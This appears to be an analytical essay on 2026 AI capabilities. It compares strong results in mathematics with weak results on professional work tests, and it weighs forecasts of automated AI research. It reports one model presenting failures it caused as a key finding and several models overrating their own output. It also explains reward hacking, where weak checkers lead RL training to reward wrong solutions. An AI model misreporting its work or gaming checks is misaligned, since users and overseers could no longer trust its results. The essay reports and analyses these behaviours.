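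Newer models took the test in November. *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) found that none of six models met the staff standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65%, 17 points below Claude Fable 5.2, although the two roughly tie on Epoch AI's index of general capability. The models reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts, had trouble picking out the key findings and preferred their own output to better work by people. However, two Claude models reached the level of a paid contractor at analysing a data centre.

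The 17-point gap is a reason for caution in predicting performance at work from benchmark scores. The previous versions of the two models give mixed evidence on whether the model that is better at mathematics is worse at work. Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* reports a record mathematics index of 170 for GPT-6 Astra, but puts it behind Fable 5.1 in software engineering, by 164 to 167. However, those two versions tied at 65% in Epoch AI's October round.

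A different set of professional tasks produced the opposite order. *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026) used 206 tasks from 11 fields, including law, finance, biology and chip design. GPT-6.2 Astra came first overall, though Kan and colleagues called it bad at software engineering. Epoch AI's tasks come from one small institute, so they can't show which model is better at professional work in general. Together the two studies suggest that the ranking depends heavily on the type of work, and that only the weakness in software engineering appears in both.

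### Guessing instead of admitting ignorance

A model that gives advice also needs to recognise when it doesn't know. The testing firm Artificial Analysis measures this with AA-Omniscience, a set of factual questions on which a model may decline to answer. The firm's "hallucination rate" ignores the questions a model gets right:

rate = wrong answers / (wrong answers + questions declined)

Artificial Analysis reports a rate of 59% for GPT-6.2 Astra in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) and gives results for three other models in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026).

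| Model | Share of missed questions on which it guessed |
|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 59% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 50% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 11% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 4% |

If each model answered 60 of 100 questions correctly, GPT-6.2 Astra would give wrong answers to about 24 of the other 40, and Gemini 4 Argon would give wrong answers to one or two. The models ran at different effort settings, so small differences mean little, but this difference is very large.

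The results bear on Alex Wei's hope that the honesty of OpenAI's gold-medal model would carry over to everyday questions, although recalling facts is not the same as reasoning and a model can lower its guessing rate by declining to answer too readily. Sixteen months after the Olympiad, OpenAI's flagship model still guessed more often than not when it didn't know the answer. Google's figures show that a leading model can guess less often. Someone who asks a model about a medicine or a contract has no safeguard like Lean, which rejects a false mathematical proof before anyone relies on it.

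### High and rising scores

Most of these results look poor only in comparison with the mathematical ones. In Epoch AI's October round, Hong and colleagues dropped basic chart-making from the test because Fable 5.1 had become good enough at it, and Epoch AI now partly automates that task. A month later Fable 5.2 scored about 82%, compared with 65% for its predecessor, though the two rounds may not be comparable. But GPT-6.2 Astra scored no higher than GPT-6 Astra had.

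Scores have also risen on other tasks. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra completed 72.6% of a set of computer-use tasks in roughly 40 minutes each, compared with 65.7% for GPT-5.6 Sol, which took nearly twice as long. Mantell and Stewart report that in six months the best models went from struggling to beat the strategy game *Slay the Spire* to winning over 90% of games at its basic difficulty. METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), also reports that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

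Mollick (2026), in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI*, calls Fable 5.2 "almost" AGI, defining AGI as an AI as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks on a computer, but finds important areas where it falls well behind people. The definition also leaves out most jobs, in which using a computer is only one task among many. Mollick's assessment is compatible with Epoch AI's results, since a model can match experts on many separate tasks and still fail to complete a whole assignment to an employer's standard.

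The mathematical record and the work tests also count success differently. If OpenAI's model fully solved 63% of 372 problems, it solved about 234, just under 6% of the 4,000 it was given. A proof is no less impressive because the same model failed on other problems, which mathematicians had also failed to solve for years. An employer, however, cares about the failures too. Comparing the best proofs of 2026 with an average score at work therefore makes general ability look further behind than it is. A fairer comparison would use average results for both, on tasks that are equally hard for people, but no one has published one.

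The models that people tested on work tasks were not always the ones that produced the proofs. OpenAI's October results came from an internal model that it had not yet released, while Epoch AI tested publicly available models. The unreleased model might have done much better at Epoch AI's tasks than GPT-6 Astra did. The Navier–Stokes proof also took about 10,000 agents, and no one has tried using that many on Epoch AI's graphics.

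This objection is weaker for GPT-6 Astra, which appears on both sides of the comparison, although OpenAI may have given it more computing power for the mathematics and its pre-release version may have differed slightly. The model improved on a mathematical limit from 1978, but when it ran a small experiment for Epoch AI, it set the cap on the length of other models' output so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented those failures as a key finding about the models it was testing.

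## Is mathematics an early sign of what AI will do in other fields?

In 2026, AI systems settled famous open problems in mathematics, but none of six leading models could do any of a research institute's own tasks to the standard of its staff. Mathematics could still be a leading indicator if similar progress in other fields is only delayed. The length of that delay depends on why the progress came first in mathematics.

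Mathematics has not always been ahead of other fields in AI. In 2020 GPT-3 could write fluent prose but got nine out of ten five-digit additions wrong. Mathematics pulled clearly ahead only after developers turned to large-scale reinforcement learning (RL), beginning with o1 in 2024, so it probably leads because it provides what RL needs.

### What reinforcement learning needs

RL makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a reward, so the rewards have to go to the right attempts. Suppose that a model solves a problem with probability p, and that a checker accepts every correct solution but also a fraction f of the wrong ones. By Bayes' rule,

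share of rewarded solutions that are correct = p / (p + f(1 − p))

| Chance that an attempt is correct | Checker accepts 5% of wrong solutions | Checker accepts 0.1% | Checker accepts none |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 95% | 99.9% | 100% |
| 10% | 69% | 99% | 100% |
| 1% | 17% | 91% | 100% |
| 0.1% | 2% | 50% | 100% |

A checker that accepts 5% of wrong solutions works well on problems that the model solves half the time. On problems that it solves once in a thousand attempts, 98% of the rewards go to wrong solutions, and the model learns to produce wrong solutions that the checker accepts. Researchers call this reward hacking. Hard problems therefore need a nearly perfect checker, such as the programs that check formal proofs in mathematics. In a field where people have to judge the answers, training may go well until the problems get hard and then stall.

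Developers also need plenty of problems of the right difficulty. With GRPO, the RL method used in most of the transfer experiments, a model learns only from problems that it solves in some attempts but not others. A model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts will have at least one success in a group of 16 attempts only 1.6% of the time, compared with 81% for a model that succeeds once in ten. In mathematics, a program can create problems of intermediate difficulty by changing an equation or adding a condition. A program can also invent many disputes between landlords and tenants, but it can't supply the right outcome for each.

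Finally, a failed proof wastes only computing time. If a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts, it has a 99.3% chance of at least one success in 500, and a perfect checker will find it. Training also takes much longer when feedback is slow. A thousand rounds take about a week if each result comes back in ten minutes, but 250 years if each depends on a company's next quarterly accounts.

Other kinds of work share these features to different degrees. The ratings below are rough.

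| Work | Cheap, reliable check | Supply of problems | Cost of a failed attempt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Formal proof | Yes | Unlimited | Computing time |
| Proof in ordinary language | Fairly good, by experts or trained models | Unlimited | Computing time |
| Software | Partial, by running tests | Large | Small before release |
| AI research | Partial, by measuring the new model | Large | Computing time, and a lot of it for big models |
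| Legal advice | Poor, since good lawyers disagree | Old cases | Perhaps the client's case |
| Running a small business | Profit, after months or years | Mostly simulations | Money and customers |

Software is marked only "partial" because tests miss many problems in code. In early 2025, METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks. The agent's code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review.

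### Hilton's forecast of a long gap

Jacob Hilton, who works on the theory of AI alignment, expected these differences to keep mathematics ahead for years. In *Superhuman math AI will plausibly arrive significantly before broad automation*, written after the Olympiad gold medals of 2025, he describes a plausible world around 2030 in which AI is vastly superhuman at mathematics but worse than people at most white-collar jobs. By "vastly superhuman" he means that AI can take a couple of hours to prove or disprove a statement that would take a human mathematician about ten years.

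He thought AI could reach that level within four to eight years. Board games and video games had needed relatively little research once a program could score the play. Surpassing humans in mathematics would require a varied supply of problems and a reliable way to translate ordinary mathematical language into formal notation, and he thought language models were close to providing both. He seems to have been right about translation, since GPT-6 Astra translated all ten of its results from the summer of 2026 into Lean.

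Hilton expected other work to lag behind mathematics. Progress had been slower where results are hard to verify, and he found AI's ability to manage a small business unimpressive next to its mathematics. Many jobs also have vague goals, and success may take months to show. He expected companies to pay eventually to collect feedback on such work, but building the means to collect it could take years, so he found a lag of two to five years or more quite plausible.

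His third reason was revenue. AI companies were earning about 0.01% of world GDP. OpenAI projected that its revenue would grow tenfold in four years, and another four years at that pace would bring the industry to about 1% by 2033. This reason is now much weaker because revenue has grown faster than Hilton's extrapolation. By July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic alone had annualised revenue of $100 billion, or roughly 0.1% of world GDP, a level his extrapolation reaches only in 2029. Todd's *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* gives growth rates for the leading companies, not counting Google's Gemini. The table shows when revenue would reach 1% of today's world GDP at each rate, starting from July 2026.

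| Growth per year | Where the rate comes from | Date of reaching 1% |
|---|---|---|
| 1.8 times | Hilton's extrapolation | Mid-2030 |
| 3.2 times | 2024 | Mid-2028 |
| 4.7 times | 2025 | Early 2028 |
| 8 times | 2026 so far, annualised | August 2027 |

Revenue cannot keep growing eightfold a year for long. Todd attributes the rise to Anthropic, which had been growing about tenfold a year while OpenAI grew three- or fourfold, and asks whether Anthropic can keep up that pace once it earns most of the total revenue. Revenue is only a rough sign of automation, because AI companies could earn a lot from coding tools while other office work hardly changes. Hilton's arguments about verification and data don't depend on revenue.

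### Two ways the gap could close

One reader who replied to Hilton doubted that formal notation was the key. The gold-medal models of 2025 wrote in ordinary language, and the reader guessed that their developers had found robust ways for AI to check informal proofs. If such checking also works for other tasks that are fairly easy to check, such as much of software engineering, AI should improve at those tasks along with mathematics.

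Hilton agreed that formal proofs had probably not driven the 2025 results. But he suspected that training still relied on known answers or model solutions, which are not available for problems beyond human ability. He expected AI to improve at easily checked software work about as fast as at mathematics, and more slowly at less clearly defined work, which makes up most of the economy. Evidence from 2026 supports him so far. GPT-5.4 gave olympiad proofs almost the same marks as human reviewers did, yet months later newer models still rated their own office work above better work by people.

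Another reply was a purely logical argument from proofs to programs, based on the Curry–Howard correspondence. In a suitable formal language, a proof that every list has a sorted version is also a program that sorts lists. A superhuman prover would therefore be a superhuman programmer, at least in that language. But someone still has to specify exactly what the program should do, which is a large part of the work in most software projects.

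Hilton had deliberately left out the possibility that AI would speed up its own development. In the more serious reply, a reader objected that Hilton's conclusion might depend heavily on this assumption, and estimated that automating research engineering alone might triple the pace of AI progress. The gap between mathematics and office work could then close in a year or two, even if mathematical skill did not transfer to any other field.

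### Patel: mathematics as a preview of AI research

*The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (Patel, 2026) makes this route to other fields its main argument. Earlier in 2026 the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel would have put superintelligence most of a decade away. By November he expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years, and the best experts in every field by 2030. His argument runs roughly like this:

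1. AI has become extremely good at well-scoped mathematical problems, through great persistence and by combining ideas from different fields.
2. Most progress in AI research comes from the same kind of work, so AI will soon be extremely good at that too.
3. Automated research will fit as much progress as separates GPT-3 from GPT-6 into a single year.
4. Better learning methods help in every field, so the other fields will follow.

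AI's record in mathematics supports the claim about mathematics, and data exist on how much AI already speeds up AI research. The claim that AI research resembles the mathematics AI does well is an analogy, and the single-year figure is a projection.

Patel supports the analogy with the transformer, the design behind today's language models. Researchers knew about attention, a technique that lets a model draw on distant parts of a text, before the transformer appeared in 2017. The AI researcher Sholto Douglas thinks people could have combined the existing ideas two years earlier than they did, and Patel expects tireless agents to find such combinations quickly. But hindsight makes the right combination look obvious, and an agent in 2015 would have had to pick it out from many others.

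Testing those combinations is also expensive. OpenAI's 10,000 agents could pursue different lines of argument on the Navier–Stokes problem with no expense beyond running the agents, but testing 10,000 new language model designs requires 10,000 training runs. Researchers save money by testing on small models, but a change that helps a small model may not help a large one.

Patel's argument about what each field values is stronger. Mathematicians want to understand why something is true, so a long list of settled conjectures may be worth little to them. But an AI company will use a training recipe that nobody understands, as long as it works.

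### The objections Patel answers

A reader called Jim, who uses AI at work every day, replied that he was seeing nothing like this. Patel concedes in *Responding to objections to recursive self-improvement* (2026) that AI is still worse than people at almost everything. He says GPT-6 can solve a Millennium Prize problem but can't be his video editor. His forecast only requires AI to become excellent at AI research, because that would produce better models, which would then master the other work.

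Cindy Wu argues that researchers can improve a score automatically only after someone has defined one that measures the right thing, and that turning vague goals into such scores is most of the work of building general AI. Patel answers that AI research already has good measures, including how well a model predicts text it hasn't seen, how fast it masters an unfamiliar video game, how many open mathematical problems it solves, and whether a model trained only on writing from before 1700 could work out general relativity.

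These are real measures of progress, but all of them have clear results. Two models that roughly tied on general capability scored very differently on Epoch AI's office tasks, so a company could raise its measured scores for a year without knowing how much its models had improved at such work.

Wu also argued that new abilities need new data. Patel cites a study he funded, in which better data explained more of the progress in pretraining from 2019 to 2026 than better model designs did. The data had improved mainly because machine-learning researchers found better ways to filter text and generate more of it, which took no expertise in law or medicine. This answers only part of the objection, because the study covers pretraining. Developers also pay for specialised material from particular industries, which lawyers or accountants may have to produce and judge.

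Patel's best historical evidence is that learning methods have spread between fields before. Researchers invented the transformer for translation, and it also worked for images. They developed reasoning models on school mathematics and simple programming, and people now use them for many other tasks. On this account, mathematics is an early sign because developers try new methods on it first. The history doesn't show that a method works equally well in every field, or how long it takes to spread.

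### Ord: proof is not the whole of mathematics

In *Mathematics is Much More than Proof*, published in August 2026, the philosopher Toby Ord questions how much of mathematics AI has mastered. He describes how machines took over calculation, then the manipulation of formulas, and are now taking over proof. He argues that two deeper kinds of work remain, asking good questions and opening new fields.

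A prover still needs good questions because it cannot try every possible statement. An 80-character line using 50 symbols can be written in about 10¹³⁶ ways. A machine testing a million lines a second since the Big Bang would have tested only about 4 × 10²³. Mathematicians somehow find interesting questions without first generating all the dull ones. Hao Wang's disappointment with the trivial theorems his program kept shows how hard that is to automate.

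Ord also measures a question's share of a discovery in bits of information. If a theorem takes 1,000 bits to state, the question of whether it is true already contains 999 of them, and the answer adds one. This neatly shows that questions carry content, but it doesn't measure difficulty, since finding the one missing bit for Erdős's conjecture about unit distances took 80 years.

New fields change which questions people can ask. Before the seventeenth century nobody could state a problem in probability theory, and Ord thinks someone could have explained the key ideas of curved or higher-dimensional geometry to Euclid in an afternoon. He finds very little evidence that AI can create new fields. Nobody has a good benchmark for this, so RL also has no reliable reward to train on. He allows that AI may learn to do it soon anyway.

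Patel replies that Ord's point supports the opposite conclusion, because AI solved a Millennium Prize problem without any of these abilities. He adds that AI research needs them less than mathematics does. He is right about what AI can achieve when someone else has chosen the question. His second claim is doubtful, because choosing which experiments are worth a costly training run is much like choosing which questions are worth asking.

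Ord's observation also helps to explain why AI advanced in mathematics before other fields. Within mathematics, AI has advanced much further at proving theorems, which a program can check, than at choosing questions, although the same companies work on both. Hilton thinks AI companies put more effort into mathematics, partly for the publicity and the general research discoveries, but effort alone would not explain this gap. There is no benchmark for asking questions, however, so AI could be better at it than anyone has noticed.

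Some mathematicians expect AI to master even this part of mathematics. Daniel Litt cautioned in 2025 against reading too much into the Olympiad medals, but in *A beginning for mathematics* (2026) he assumes that AI will soon be superhuman at most or all aspects of the subject.

### What METR found at Anthropic

The most important data behind Patel's forecast comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). As Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) recounts, METR's staff spent eleven weeks at Anthropic, held about fifteen interviews and examined internal data. They concluded that the company's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, but they would not have been surprised if the true figure were closer to 1.3 or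 3 times.

The published evidence is Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's capability index. Since October 2025, scores on it have risen 1.9 times as fast as before (95% confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). Other reasonable analyses give 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI is responsible for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration. If so, AI accounts for about 0.7 of the extra 0.9, and AI alone would have made progress 1.7 times as fast.

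Outsiders can't check much of this, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. But the result surprised close observers, including METR's own team, which suggests that METR was not just confirming what it expected. Mowshowitz (2026) notes in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that the team had not expected a substantial acceleration, and that the researcher Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year.

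If AI really has doubled the pace of progress, it must have sped up the researchers themselves by much more. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, estimates how much. Ajeya Cotra works at METR but did not work on the assessment. Models improve through better algorithms and through more computing power, so if computing power grows no faster than before, algorithms have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Researchers also need computing power for experiments, so she assumes that

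pace of algorithmic progress ∝ √(labour × computing power for experiments)

Doubling the pace with the same computing power then takes four times the labour, and tripling it takes nine times. Good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones, so she settles on a tenfold speed-up, which is very uncertain. Anthropic's staff informally report a speed-up of about twelvefold.

Such reports can be badly wrong. In a trial METR ran in early 2025, experienced developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools were making them faster. OpenAI's survey of its own researchers also suggests a much smaller effect at that company. A team whose labour had become ten times as productive could lose 90% of its staff and still do as much as before. OpenAI's median researcher would give up only 40% of staff to keep the company's agents, which implies that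 the agents multiply labour by about 1.7. That is far below ten, although OpenAI is a different company and colleagues do more than supply labour.

METR's finding also can't support the last step of Patel's argument, because it concerns well-specified tasks, where the link between mathematics and other work was already strongest. METR is uncertain how its figures relate to broader real-world ability, and found that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions by itself to the most important parts of training a model. The assessment is good evidence that progress has sped up where results are easy to check, but it gives little indication of when models will write good legal advice.

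### The AI Futures Project and Ege Erdil

The AI Futures Project, known for its *AI 2027* scenario, shortened its forecasts five days after METR published. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expect a "superhuman AI researcher" to arrive in 2027 unless developers deliberately slow down. They use the term for the point at which a company would rather have only automated researchers than a team of the world's best human researchers without AI. Before the update, Daniel Kokotajlo had the earliest forecast, with even odds of arrival before 2029. The forecasters also give a 35–65% chance that AI will beat top experts at virtually all tasks before 2028.

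Their largest single piece of evidence was METR's assessment, not anything in mathematics. In August their most aggressive model had given less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress 1.7 times by November. They then extended several trends, which give these dates for a superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Date |
|---|---|
| Their earlier model, keeping only runs that match the 1.7-fold speed-up | February 2027 |
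| A straight-line trend in "research taste" | July or September 2027 |
| The share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Researchers' own reports of how much AI helps them | Mid-2028 |

The four methods give similar dates, but much of their data comes from one company over about a year. If something temporary caused the acceleration, or if Anthropic's researchers overestimate how much AI helps them, several of the dates will be wrong together. Research taste, the ability to choose promising experiments, is also close to what Ord says nobody can measure. Lifland and colleagues infer it from a model of the rate of progress.

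In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (Patel, 2026), Kokotajlo discussed these forecasts with Ege Erdil, a researcher at Google DeepMind. Erdil's median date for full automation is 2040. He gives about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion will produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, while Kokotajlo puts it above 50%.

Kokotajlo and Erdil disagree mainly about whether AI can keep improving itself with a fixed amount of computing power and real-world data. Kokotajlo thinks automated researchers would find so many efficiencies that progress would probably speed up dramatically. Erdil doesn't think the evidence justifies much confidence in that. If he is right, AI research could become as automated as mathematical proof and still advance only as fast as companies can build data centres and gather data.

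Patel's earlier interview with Erdil and Tamay Besiroglu gives a broader reason for patience. The Industrial Revolution required engines, but also changes in farming, transport, law and finance at about the same time. Very clever AI might likewise be only one of many changes the economy needs.

### What would count against each view

Most of these forecasts are specific enough for events in 2027 or 2028 to count against them.

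| View | Observation that would count against it |
|---|---|
| Mathematics moved first because its results are easy to check | In 2027 models improve as fast at work that only experts can judge as at work that a program can check |
| Hilton: a gap of several years | By the end of 2028 AI does most white-collar jobs as well as people, although it has sped up AI research very little |
| Hilton's critics: skill at checking proofs will carry over | In 2028 models mark new proofs as well as mathematicians do, but still can't tell a good business report from a bad one |
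| Patel: mathematics previews AI research | At the end of 2028 AI companies still rely on people to choose experiments and interpret the results |
| Patel: automated AI research will bring the other fields | AI matches the best AI researchers in 2027, but at the end of 2028 it still can't edit his videos |
| Ord: people keep an advantage in asking questions | By 2028 many mathematicians are working in a new field that grew out of questions an AI system chose |
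| AI Futures Project: a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 | In January 2028 companies would still choose the best human researchers over AI alone, and nobody has deliberately slowed down |
| Erdil: no explosion from software alone | In 2027 or 2028 a company's progress becomes several times faster with no matching growth in computing power |

Some of these views are harder to prove wrong than others because they come with conditions. Hilton's forecast doesn't apply if AI greatly speeds up AI research, and the AI Futures Project's doesn't apply if companies or governments slow development down. More proofs of famous theorems would do little to show which view is right, since all of them are consistent with such proofs.

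Even a clear result wouldn't settle the disagreement. If AI better than any human expert arrives before 2029, the likelihood ratio will be at least 50/20, or 2.5, in favour of Kokotajlo's view over Erdil's. If it doesn't, the ratio will be at least 80/50, or 1.6, in favour of Erdil's. Erdil also expects that by the end of 2027, AI will be able to beat any video game on the Steam store and robots will be able to fold laundry at roughly human speed.
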